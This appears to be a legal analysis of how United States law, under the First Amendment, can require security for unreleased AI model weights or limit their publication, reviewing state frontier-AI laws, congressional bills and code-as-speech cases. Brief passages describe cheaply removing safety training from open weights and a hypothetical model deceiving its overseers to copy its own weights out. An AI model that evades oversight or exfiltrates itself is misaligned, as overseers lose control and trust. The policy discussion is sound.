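# Securing Unreleased AI Model Weights and Restricting Their Publication: Two Kinds of Rule Under the First Amendment

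## What model weights are and two ways the law can deal with them

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model acquires in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights, the model's architecture, software to run it and enough computing power can operate the model. United States law can deal with dangerous weights in two ways. It can require a developer that keeps its weights private to protect them from theft, or it can limit a developer's freedom to publish them. Limits on publishing raise questions under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech from the government, because publishing a file is at least arguably a form of expression. It is less clear whether a duty to prevent theft raises the same questions, or how much safety that duty could provide on its own.

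Current models are neural networks, programs made of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products and a constant, and puts the sum through a fixed function, so for inputs x₁ to xₙ it computes f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). Training repeatedly adjusts the weights and constants against examples until the outputs improve. The adjusted numbers encode what the model has learned, as the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explains in *Background*, a chapter of its report on published weights. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, studied the subject under a 2023 executive order.

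Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying its weights costs almost nothing. A model with ten billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 20 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. A model a hundred times larger fits on a portable drive.

### Hosted and downloadable models

Developers choose how much access to give. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) arranges the choices on a scale, roughly as follows.

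| Access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted application | Use the model through a particular app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from other software | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| API with fine-tuning | Also train the hosted model further for a special purpose | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Open weights | Download the model and run it | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 |
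| Weights, data and code | Also study and reuse the training materials | BigScience's BLOOM |

In the first four rows, the weights stay with the developer, so a chatbot with millions of users can still run on unreleased, or closed, weights. "Open-weight" is a looser term than "open source". *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, the software foundation behind the Firefox browser, looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the training-data information that the standard definition of open source requires. That information matters much more for rebuilding a model than for running one.

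A hosted model runs on servers the developer controls, and the user sends a request and receives only the answer. The developer can screen requests, close an account, repair a fault for every user at once, or cut off access altogether. Access to Anthropic's Fable 5 narrowed in mid-June 2026 after the Trump administration imposed export controls on it. Fortune (2026) reported that the company restored access worldwide about two weeks later.

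A developer has no such switch for a model that people have downloaded. Users run it on their own or rented machines, and their data never reaches the developer. A hospital may want this privacy for its patients' records, but it also keeps the developer from seeing misuse.

Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the model's safeguards. Some are filters in the surrounding software, which someone running a private copy can leave out. Others are refusals that the developer trained into the weights, which further training can undo. In its chapter on misuse, NTIA's *Public Safety* cites a 2023 experiment that removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 while keeping the model's performance.

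Anyone who has the model can also pass it on, altered or not. The French company Mistral AI released one model, Mixtral 8x7B, through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a real barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere. The original developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

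Hosted models can be misused too. Users "jailbreak" them with cleverly worded prompts, and researchers have removed protections from GPT-4 through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. An industry letter of July 2026, which Simon Willison (2026) quotes in *Open letters about AI development*, adds that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". But a host can still monitor the data going into its model and mix safety examples into a customer's fine-tuning. NTIA found that these measures do not reliably work once others have the weights.

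Developers can do more before release. Bengio and colleagues review evidence that removing harmful material from the training data protects against malicious fine-tuning about ten times as well as defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities. OpenAI used techniques of this kind on its open gpt-oss models and reported that versions it had deliberately fine-tuned for harm stayed below its high-capability thresholds. It remains uncertain how well such protections work against real attackers.

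Open release also has benefits that any limit would put at risk. Outside researchers can examine a model for flaws, and people with little money can adapt it to languages and tasks that its developer ignored. Mozilla describes East African farmers who diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone with no signal.

A thief who copies closed weights can do the same things with them as someone who downloads open ones. The thief may well get a better model, since closed models are on average more capable. Thieves also have less reason to use a model responsibly because, as Bengio and colleagues note, they escape the reputational, legal and commercial pressures on legitimate developers. So dangerous people can get weights either by stealing them or by downloading ones that the developer chose to publish.

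### The two kinds of rule

That difference lets us sort legal rules by whether they stop a developer that wants to publish its weights or require a developer that does not want to publish them to guard them.

A publication limit is a rule that restricts the release of model weights by someone willing to publish them. It may forbid, delay or penalise an open-weight release, or require a licence for it. A weight-security duty is a rule that requires a developer to protect the weights it keeps from theft, tampering and unauthorised transfer. Unauthorised transfer includes exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of weights out of the developer's systems by an outsider, an insider or the model itself.

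A security rule can also limit publication, depending on what "unauthorised" means. If the developer's own permission is enough to authorise a transfer, the developer can still publish whenever it likes. If the government's permission is necessary, the rule limits publication, even if its title includes the word "security".

Washington began seriously considering limits on publishing model weights in July 2026, after a Chinese developer released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration weighed action against open models, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Dozens of companies, but not Anthropic, signed the industry letter urging the administration not to restrict them. By September, in Mozilla's account, Washington had "debated a ban and declined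 it". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that open weights potentially carry more risk than closed ones because "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn" (quoted in eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*), but he opposed banning them. Anthropic's position is that the law should require safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

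How the test applies to that proposal depends on what happens when a model fails a required safety test. If the developer must report the results but may still publish, the rule may delay publication but doesn't prevent it. If the failure blocks release, the rule is a publication limit for any developer that wanted to publish, even though it also applies to closed models.

Larkfield, an invented company, has two models that illustrate the two kinds of rule. It sells access to model A through an API and never intends to release its weights. It has finished model B and wants to post that model's weights for anyone to download.

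Under a weight-security duty, Larkfield might have to restrict which employees can copy A's weights, encrypt the files, log every access, admit an auditor and report any break-in. The duty would also cover B while B stays in-house. If the statute lets Larkfield decide whether to release B, the duty to protect B would end on release, because its weights would no longer be secret.

Larkfield might still sue because it thinks the precautions are too expensive, the standard is too vague to follow, or the agency reads the statute too broadly. Those complaints are about the burden of compliance. Larkfield would not be complaining that the government is keeping it from publishing A, because it does not want to publish A. An employee who believes A should be public might have that complaint, but trade-secret law and the employment contract already restrict the employee's ability to publish it.

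A publication limit applies to B but not to A. Congress might forbid the release of any model above a set level of capability, require a licence, or make Larkfield wait ninety days while an agency runs tests. It might also allow the release but fine Larkfield afterwards if B proves dangerous. Each of these rules would restrict or penalise the publication of something Larkfield wants to make public. They would also affect the university laboratory that planned to study B, the start-up that planned to build on it, and the website that planned to host it, though a court might not hear a challenge from each of them.

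Larkfield would not need to break the law before challenging it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a Colorado counsellor challenged a state ban on "conversion therapy" for minors (attempts to change their sexual orientation or gender identity) before the state had acted against her. The Court let her suit proceed. Lower courts had found that she had spoken with clients in ways the law now forbade and would continue to do so if the law didn't exist, and Colorado had declined to rule out enforcing it against her. Larkfield would similarly need to show that it had a real plan to release B and faced a credible threat of enforcement.

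It could then challenge the law only as it applies to B, or challenge the whole law on its face. A facial challenge could achieve more, but the Supreme Court has deliberately made it harder to win.

### How a First Amendment case proceeds

Courts usually analyze a free-speech claim in steps, which the Congressional Research Service sets out in *Freedom of Speech* (2024), a guide for members of Congress.

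The first question is coverage, meaning whether the government is regulating speech at all. Speech includes words, pictures and video, the acts of creating and distributing them, and conduct whose message onlookers would probably understand, such as burning a flag at a protest. Many rules affect speakers without regulating speech. If a city enforces an ordinary health rule against a building, the First Amendment does not apply just because the tenant sells books. When a rule falls outside coverage, the government needs at most a rational basis for it, the easiest standard to meet. The government may still usually punish a few old categories of covered speech, including fraud and defamation.

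If the rule does restrict protected speech, the court generally considers whether it is content-based or content-neutral. A town's cap on the volume of music at its park bandshell is content-neutral because it applies equally to hymns and protest songs. A ban on protest songs is content-based because enforcing it requires an official to know what a song is about. A rule that bans songs against the mayor but allows songs in the mayor's favour discriminates by viewpoint, which courts treat as an especially serious form of content regulation.

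Whether a rule is content-based or content-neutral largely determines the level of scrutiny, meaning how good the government's reasons must be and how closely the rule must fit them. Content-neutral rules usually get intermediate scrutiny. The government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the rule may not burden substantially more speech than that interest requires. A limit on the volume of music after ten at night, so that neighbours can sleep, has a good chance of passing this test. A ban on all music at all hours would probably fail, because most of the music it bans would not keep anyone awake. Most content-based rules get strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of serving it. The town would have to show that no rule less restrictive than its ban on protest songs would serve its interest, and governments rarely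 manage to show that.

At either level, the government has to prove that the harm is real and "not merely conjectural", a phrase the Congressional Research Service takes from the case law. This may be difficult to prove for a publication limit. As NTIA observed, most research on what these models can do uses models already released, so the evidence that would justify holding a model back may become available only after its release.

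It also matters whether a rule applies before or after someone speaks. A prior restraint is a rule or order that stops speech before it happens. A town imposes one if it makes residents submit leaflets for approval before handing them out, but not if it only holds them liable for any libel afterwards. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints because they resemble the licensing of printers in sixteenth- and seventeenth-century England, though a licence that serves health or safety, and has nothing to do with suppressing speech, raises less concern. Nobody can recall weights once they are published, so a publication limit is most useful before release, which is also when courts are most suspicious of it.

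An incidental burden on speech is one that comes from a rule aimed at something else. The standard example is a ban on outdoor fires. It stops a protester from burning a flag for the same reason it would stop them from burning leaves, so strict scrutiny does not apply.

Colorado argued that its therapy law belonged in this class because it regulated treatment and affected speech only incidentally. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument by eight votes to one. The counsellor only talked with her clients, and the state objected to what she said. The Court reasoned that the law might regulate conduct alone in many other cases, but that did not change its effect on her speech. A court would approach Larkfield's case the same way, starting from what the rule forbids the company to do with model B, regardless of what Congress had called the rule.

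## Laws that require developers to secure unreleased weights

No American statute requires a developer like Larkfield to encrypt its weights or log every access to them. California, New York and Illinois instead require the largest developers to describe how they secure their weights, and then to do what they described. A stricter law would set the standard of protection itself, as European Union law does in general terms. A law can also require a developer to report a theft, whatever precautions the law requires.

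### Describing the security

California acted first with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. A company that trains one is a frontier developer, and it is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Only large frontier developers have to describe their security.

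A covered company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it manages catastrophic risks. The seventh of the ten topics the framework must cover is the company's cybersecurity practices "to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by people inside or outside the company.

"Transfer" covers copying the weights out, and "modification" covers tampering, such as an insider planting hidden behaviour in a model. It is unclear whether a model that copies out its own weights counts as an internal party. Another of the ten topics, the risks of using a model inside the company, expressly includes a model that gets around human oversight.

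The act does not define "unreleased", but the term most naturally covers the weights of hosted models, because it describes the weights rather than the model. A company could argue that a hosted model's weights stop being "unreleased" when the service opens, since the act elsewhere requires it to publish each model's "release date", which for a hosted model is presumably that day. That reading would end the weights' protection just when thieves could learn how valuable they are.

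This topic no longer applies to a model's weights once the developer posts them. The developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day of release, and a large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, but the decision to post is the developer's own and needs nobody's permission. "Unauthorized" can therefore only mean without the developer's authority, so SB 53 imposes a duty to secure weights and doesn't limit their publication.

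The public may learn little about the security itself, because a developer can redact what it needs to in order to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the full text for five years and describe what it removed and why, so far as that is safe. Allowing redactions is sensible, since a full account of the defences would help a thief. A company might still object that having to publish the document at all is compelled speech, but that objection is to publication and would not affect a duty to guard the weights.

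As first passed in 2025, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required a safety and security protocol that included protections against unauthorised access and misuse, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The act also forbade developers to release a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban limited publication for anyone who wanted to post weights, though it applied to hosted models too.

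The ban appears to be gone. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the entire original article with one that has headings for transparency, reporting and disclosure but none for a prohibition. The headings are weak evidence, because the ban in the original text, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, also sat under a heading about transparency. The source of the new wording is better evidence. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing one "core regulatory template", and neither California's act nor Illinois's forbids releasing a model on the grounds that it is dangerous.

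New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires a developer's framework to cover cybersecurity for unreleased weights, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act applies to developers that make frontier models available in New York, with the same computing threshold as California's law. A company that only hosts models that others developed is not a frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If a developer keeps its weights on rented computers, a cloud company that only hosts them has no duty of its own under the act, so the developer's framework would have to address the risk of theft.

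Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Senate had passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's record of the bill, *IL SB0315*. The act's thresholds and its wording on weights are the same as California's.

From January 1, 2028, the Illinois act requires developers to have a framework that describes how they approach safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access to weights, and to follow that framework. It doesn't separately require them to adopt safeguards. Some lawyers have read the act as stronger than this. Nee, in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, writes that it requires developers to adopt such safeguards from January 1, 2027, which is when the act takes effect but a year before the framework duty starts. A company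 that published nothing about securing its weights would break the law, but one that published a modest plan and carried it out probably would not.

Illinois also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless the developer has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement covers matters such as ownership, office addresses and contact details. Although this requirement resembles a licence, the act gives the state agency no power to reject a model as too dangerous.

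None of these framework duties covers a smaller company with a dangerous model. A start-up with $50 million in revenue may hold weights that a foreign government wants, but none of the three states requires it to describe how it protects them. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that smaller developers' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and suggested that the state may need another law then.

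### Keeping to the description

The words "implement" and "comply with" make the framework enforceable. Suppose Larkfield is large enough for SB 53 to apply, and it promises in its framework that two security officers will approve every copy of model A's weights. A manager then lets a contractor make a copy with only one approval. Larkfield has failed to comply with its framework, and California can seek a penalty even if the contractor is honest and the copy never leaves the building.

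If Larkfield had promised only "appropriate access controls", the state would find a breach much harder to prove. The duty is therefore strictest for companies that describe their security most precisely, which gives their lawyers a reason to keep the description vague. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make.

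A developer can also change its promises. It must review the framework at least once a year, and when it makes a material change it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The act does not require the change to be an improvement. Larkfield could drop its two-officer rule on the first of the month and announce this on the thirtieth. Having to defend the decision in public might deter it, but the state could not refuse the change.

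The same mechanism can hold a developer to a promise about publishing. If Larkfield promised in its framework not to post the weights of any model above a certain capability level, and model B was above that level, posting B's weights would breach the framework. California could then penalise the release even though no statute forbids it. Larkfield could avoid the penalty by amending the framework before posting the weights.

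The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company with a framework duty and a much smaller share for the leading ones. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect them. The act has no rule for counting violations, so a hundred unapproved copies might count as one violation or a hundred.

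Illinois also caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, but raises the cap to $3 million for each later one. New York's original act allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports. The amended version cut these caps to the amounts Illinois later adopted.

California does not routinely inspect developers, so it will probably learn of breaches mainly from employees. The act protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. A security engineer who saw the contractor make that copy would probably qualify. The act also prohibits a company from making materially false statements about its compliance with its framework,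 unless it made them reasonably and in good faith, so it covers a developer that advertises strong security it knows it lacks.

Illinois has gone further with the country's first law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes. From January 1, 2028, an outside auditor will examine whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework requirements, including the requirement to follow the framework. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls and describe any material deviation.

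The auditor can see the unredacted framework and any other material it reasonably needs. The developer cannot make the fee depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. To prevent leaks, the developer can require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit.

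An audit improves on waiting for a whistleblower, because an auditor could compare Larkfield's access logs with its two-officer rule and find the missing approval. But the auditor checks Larkfield against its own plan, so a weak plan that the company followed faithfully could pass. The act also requires the auditor to have access to expertise in the safety of frontier models but does not mention expertise in computer security, which is a different skill.

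### Meeting a set standard

None of the three states specifies how strong the protection must be. A framework does not have to aim to stop a foreign intelligence service, or even name the attackers it is meant to stop. New York's original act came closer to setting a standard by calling for reasonable protections, including against sophisticated attackers. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, also came closer.

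The state laws do give outside standards a limited role. In California and Illinois, the first topic a developer's framework must cover is how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If a federal agency published a standard for securing weights, developers would have to explain how they had dealt with it and then follow that explanation, which could be that they had adopted only part of the standard.

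Congress has considered directing a federal agency to write such guidance. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025) announced, would direct the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-making, to prepare an AI security playbook. Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a Senate version, which ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems* describes as a response to foreign theft. The NSA would look for vulnerabilities in advanced AI and issue guidance. That guidance would be useful to developers trying to protect their weights, but it would not by itself require any developer to do so.

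Cybersecurity Dive reported that another House bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, audit the security measures that protect model weights. The audit could show whether current protections are adequate, but it would not require companies to reach a particular level of security.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on September 18, 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful models to give the NSA full access to evaluate them before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The NSA would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

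In Mills's account, the "security" in the bill's title means national security. The review concerns what a model could do for an attacker, and Mills mentions no duty on the developer to guard its weights. If "full access" means giving the NSA a copy of the weights, the bill could increase the risk of theft by creating a second place to steal them from. Whether the government could stop a release after a bad result is a question about publication limits.

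The White House has relied on voluntary measures. In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up a framework for developers to work with federal agencies and ruled out mandatory licensing, as Mills notes. In September, the president and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, with minimum standards for internal controls due by January 31, 2027.

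Those standards might cover weight security, since "internal controls" could easily include rules on who may copy a model's weights and how the company checks compliance. But the term could also mean only the procedures for testing models and reporting problems to the board, and the intended meaning is unclear from the published timetable. Either way, the commitments are voluntary, so a company that fell short would break a promise to the White House but would not violate a statute. If the standards do cover weights, they may have more legal effect under California law than under federal law, because a large developer would have to address them in its California framework.

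The European Union already has a binding but loose standard. Article 55(1)(d) of its AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The duty has applied since August 2025, and it covers American companies that offer such models in Europe. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

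The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, explains part of what "adequate" means. Signatories set a security goal that names the kinds of attacker they intend to stop, which must include at least insiders and non-state outsiders. They then take measures to meet it, such as encrypting stored weights, or others that are equally effective. The developer chooses the goal but must take into account what its models can do, and a regulator can decide that the result is inadequate, a power no American state official has.

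The Code's security measures apply until the developer makes the weights available for download or securely deletes them. They don't apply to a model less capable than one already available for download, since a thief would have little reason to steal it.

### Reporting a theft

Reporting a theft doesn't prevent it, but it lets the government warn others, look for the thief and prepare for misuse. SB 53 requires frontier developers, including those below the revenue threshold, to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The definition covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and their modification or exfiltration, but only where this "results in death or bodily injury".

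Those last words exclude almost every theft at the time a report would be most useful. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies all of model A's weights in March and Larkfield discovers this in April. Larkfield has lost its most valuable asset to a hostile government, but because nobody has been hurt, this part of the definition does not require it to report anything. If the thieves use the model in an attack that kills someone in November, the theft becomes reportable. Larkfield would then have to discover that its model was used in the attack, which would be difficult because the thieves would be running it on their own computers.

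Under the act's faster deadline, a developer has 24 hours to alert the authorities when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A theft that has not yet hurt anyone does not trigger this deadline either, because it is not a critical safety incident.

The definition oddly treats theft by a model differently from theft by a person. It separately includes a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that tricked its overseers and copied itself to an outside server could therefore trigger a report even if no one was injured, but a spy who copied the weights through the same deception would not.

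SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a wider definition, which also covers thefts of weights that lead to property damage or loss. Stolen weights might themselves qualify as lost property. The wider definition helps determine which employees the law protects when they raise concerns, but it does not expand what the company has to report.

Illinois shortened the deadline to 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has happened, but it copied the narrow definition, so the change makes little difference to a theft that does not count as an incident. The duty should begin on January 1, 2027, since the act gives no later date for it. New York also allows 72 hours, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Its law is built on the same template, so it probably has the same injury requirement.

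A legislature could spare developers from reporting every stolen password and failed break-in without using the narrow definition, which covers stolen weights only if someone is hurt. New York's original act would have covered the theft or escape of model weights whenever it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The EU's Code requires signatories to make a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, expressly including the exfiltration of weights. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude more generally that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Removing seven words from the first line of the definition, from "that results" to "injury", would achieve much of this for stolen weights.

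The table compares the laws and proposals by what they require for unreleased weights.

| Law or proposal | Describe security | Keep to the description | Meet a set standard | Report a theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Yes | Yes | No | Only after death or injury, within 15 days |
| New York, amended RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes | Yes | No | Within 72 hours, probably only after death or injury |
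| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act (framework and audits from 2028) | Yes | Yes, with a yearly audit | No | Only after death or injury, within 72 hours |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Not settled | Not settled | Possibly, from January 2027 | Not settled |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | Yes, for signatories | Yes, for signatories | "Adequate" protection | Within five days, for signatories |

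## Limits on publishing weights and the code-as-speech cases

None of the state security laws would stop Larkfield from publishing model B's weights, but several proposals in Congress might. A court reviewing one of them would ask who has to act before the weights can be published, and what happens if no one does.

### Ways to limit a release

Under a licensing rule, Larkfield must apply to an agency and keep the weights private until the agency has examined B and given permission, so the agency can block publication by doing nothing.

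Under a ban, no official decides whether a model may be posted. Congress sets a threshold, such as an amount of training computation or a score on a test of biological-weapons knowledge, and makes it illegal to post a model above it. A computation threshold is easy to apply but is only a rough guide to danger, because a well-trained small model can outperform an older, larger one. An "unreasonable risk" standard is closer to Congress's concern, but Larkfield might not know it had violated that standard until a court ruled.

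Under a power to block, Larkfield may post B unless an official orders it not to. Because nobody can recall published weights, an effective power to block needs advance notice and a waiting period. During the wait, Larkfield is in much the same position as a licence applicant.

Under a liability rule, Larkfield could post B but would have to pay if B caused harm. It would be liable for harm caused by strangers it can't monitor, using copies it can't repair. If no insurer would cover that risk, liability could prevent the release as effectively as a ban.

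A testing requirement can also work as a licence. In autumn 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Like Anthropic's testing proposal, the bill would work as a licence only if a failed test could block release.

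### The proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals. Senate negotiators were drafting a fourth in September, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. None of the four is law.

| Proposal | Power over release | Other main provisions |
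|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before release of an advanced model | Regulator in the Commerce Department; evaluations |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Representative Lori Trahan) | Government may block dangerous models | Same kind of regulator and evaluations; no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government may block dangerous models | Same, plus government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
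| Senate draft (September) | Government may block unsafe models; company may challenge this in federal court | Duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks; override of state AI laws |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to a licence. Posting weights is a release in the ordinary sense, so unless the bill defines release more narrowly, Larkfield would need approval to post B if B counted as advanced. An exemption for open weights would be odd, because developers would then avoid review for the one kind of release that nobody can reverse. Schiff (2026), *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, also calls for independent monitors inside AI companies. Monitors who only evaluate and report risks would not limit publication.

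In July 2026, Obernolte's *The FRONTIER Act* proposed federal oversight of the "development and deployment" of frontier AI. That version would have let an official suspend either one, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill. It would also have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. The bill has since changed and would now leave stronger state laws alone, according to Transformer.

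Whether a power over deployment covers open weights depends on the definition of "deploy". California's SB 53 defines it as making a model available to others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, which plainly includes posting weights. A federal bill with the same definition would cover B, but one that defined deployment as running a commercial service might not.

The SAFE AI Act draft's liability rule raises a further problem. If someone downloads B, retrains it and tells it to attack a hospital's network, the attack may not count as an unintended action of Larkfield's model, because that person intended it. If B instead attacks the hospital without being told to while running on a customer's computer, the rule seems meant for exactly that case, even though Larkfield has no control over the computer. The draft's effect on open release depends largely on whether a developer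 stays liable for copies that others run and alter.

Nobody had published the text of the September Senate draft, as Stan noted, so its reach was unsettled. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were still negotiating how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. The draft would apply to models with "the most advanced capabilities", and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. If "most advanced" means ahead of everyone else, the draft would not cover an open-weight model slightly behind the leaders. If it means above a fixed level of capability, open models will eventually reach that level and be covered.

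### Why a licence is the easiest to challenge

A licensing requirement stops everyone from publishing until an official approves. If B is harmless, Larkfield would pay nothing under a liability rule but would still lose the months its application took under a licensing rule. Models become outdated quickly, so a long delay could remove most of the value of publishing.

Courts also distrust the discretion that licensing gives officials. If a law lets an agency refuse any "unsafe" model but doesn't define the word, the agency could approve the companies it likes and stall its critics. If such a scheme is closely enough connected to expression, an applicant may challenge it on its face, without waiting for a refusal or proving that officials have abused their power.

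The Supreme Court set out the procedures for the most suspect kind of licence in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films. The Court required the board to decide within a short, fixed time. To stop a film, the board itself had to go to court and prove that the film was unprotected. Under the September Senate draft, the company would instead have to sue after the government blocked its model.

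The government would reply that a licence for weights does not depend on what anyone says. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court excused a city's permit system for large events in parks from the *Freedman* procedures because the permits did not depend on the content of the event. The city still needed standards clear enough to restrain its officials. A licence for weights would be more likely to survive a challenge if the statute listed the tests that a model must pass and set a deadline for deciding each application.

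Bans and liability rules avoid part of this difficulty. A statute that punishes a release afterwards is usually not a prior restraint, though it may still fail ordinary First Amendment scrutiny. An official's order blocking a release is a prior restraint, but unlike a licensing requirement, it doesn't delay other developers unless the law also imposes a waiting period before release.

All of this matters only if the First Amendment covers publishing weights. No appeals court has decided whether it does. The closest precedents are about computer code.

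### The encryption and DVD cases

Federal appeals courts first took up the question about twenty-five years ago, in three cases that Krause (2026) reviews in detail in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Lawyers often cite them for the idea that "code is speech", but the cases differ in their reasoning.

Daniel Bernstein, a professor, wanted to publish the code for an encryption method he had devised, but federal export rules required him to get a licence first. In 1999 a divided panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

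The panel relied on a distinction between source code and object code. Programmers write source code in a language such as Python, and a computer has to translate it into object code, which is meant for machines. The majority found that cryptographers used source code to state their ideas precisely, test hypotheses and review one another's work. It offered no opinion on object code. The dissenting judge regarded encryption source code as a building tool whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages, even if academics also shared it to show what they had built.

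The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, but the dispute became moot before the rehearing could take place. Other courts still cite the opinion for its reasoning, but it is not binding precedent. This matters for AI because many leading developers are in California, where the appellate decision most helpful to someone fighting a licence is no longer law.

Peter Junger, a law professor, challenged the same export rules because he wanted to post encryption code on his website to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

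The Sixth Circuit held that Junger's code was speech without asking how anyone had actually used it. The court considered the code's function only afterwards, when it chose intermediate scrutiny as the test for the government's rules. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the rules passed that test, so Junger did not win the right to post his code.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) began when Eric Corley posted the source and object code of a program that decrypted DVDs. Film studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids trafficking in tools that break copy protection. The Second Circuit held that code could be speech but upheld the law and the order against him.

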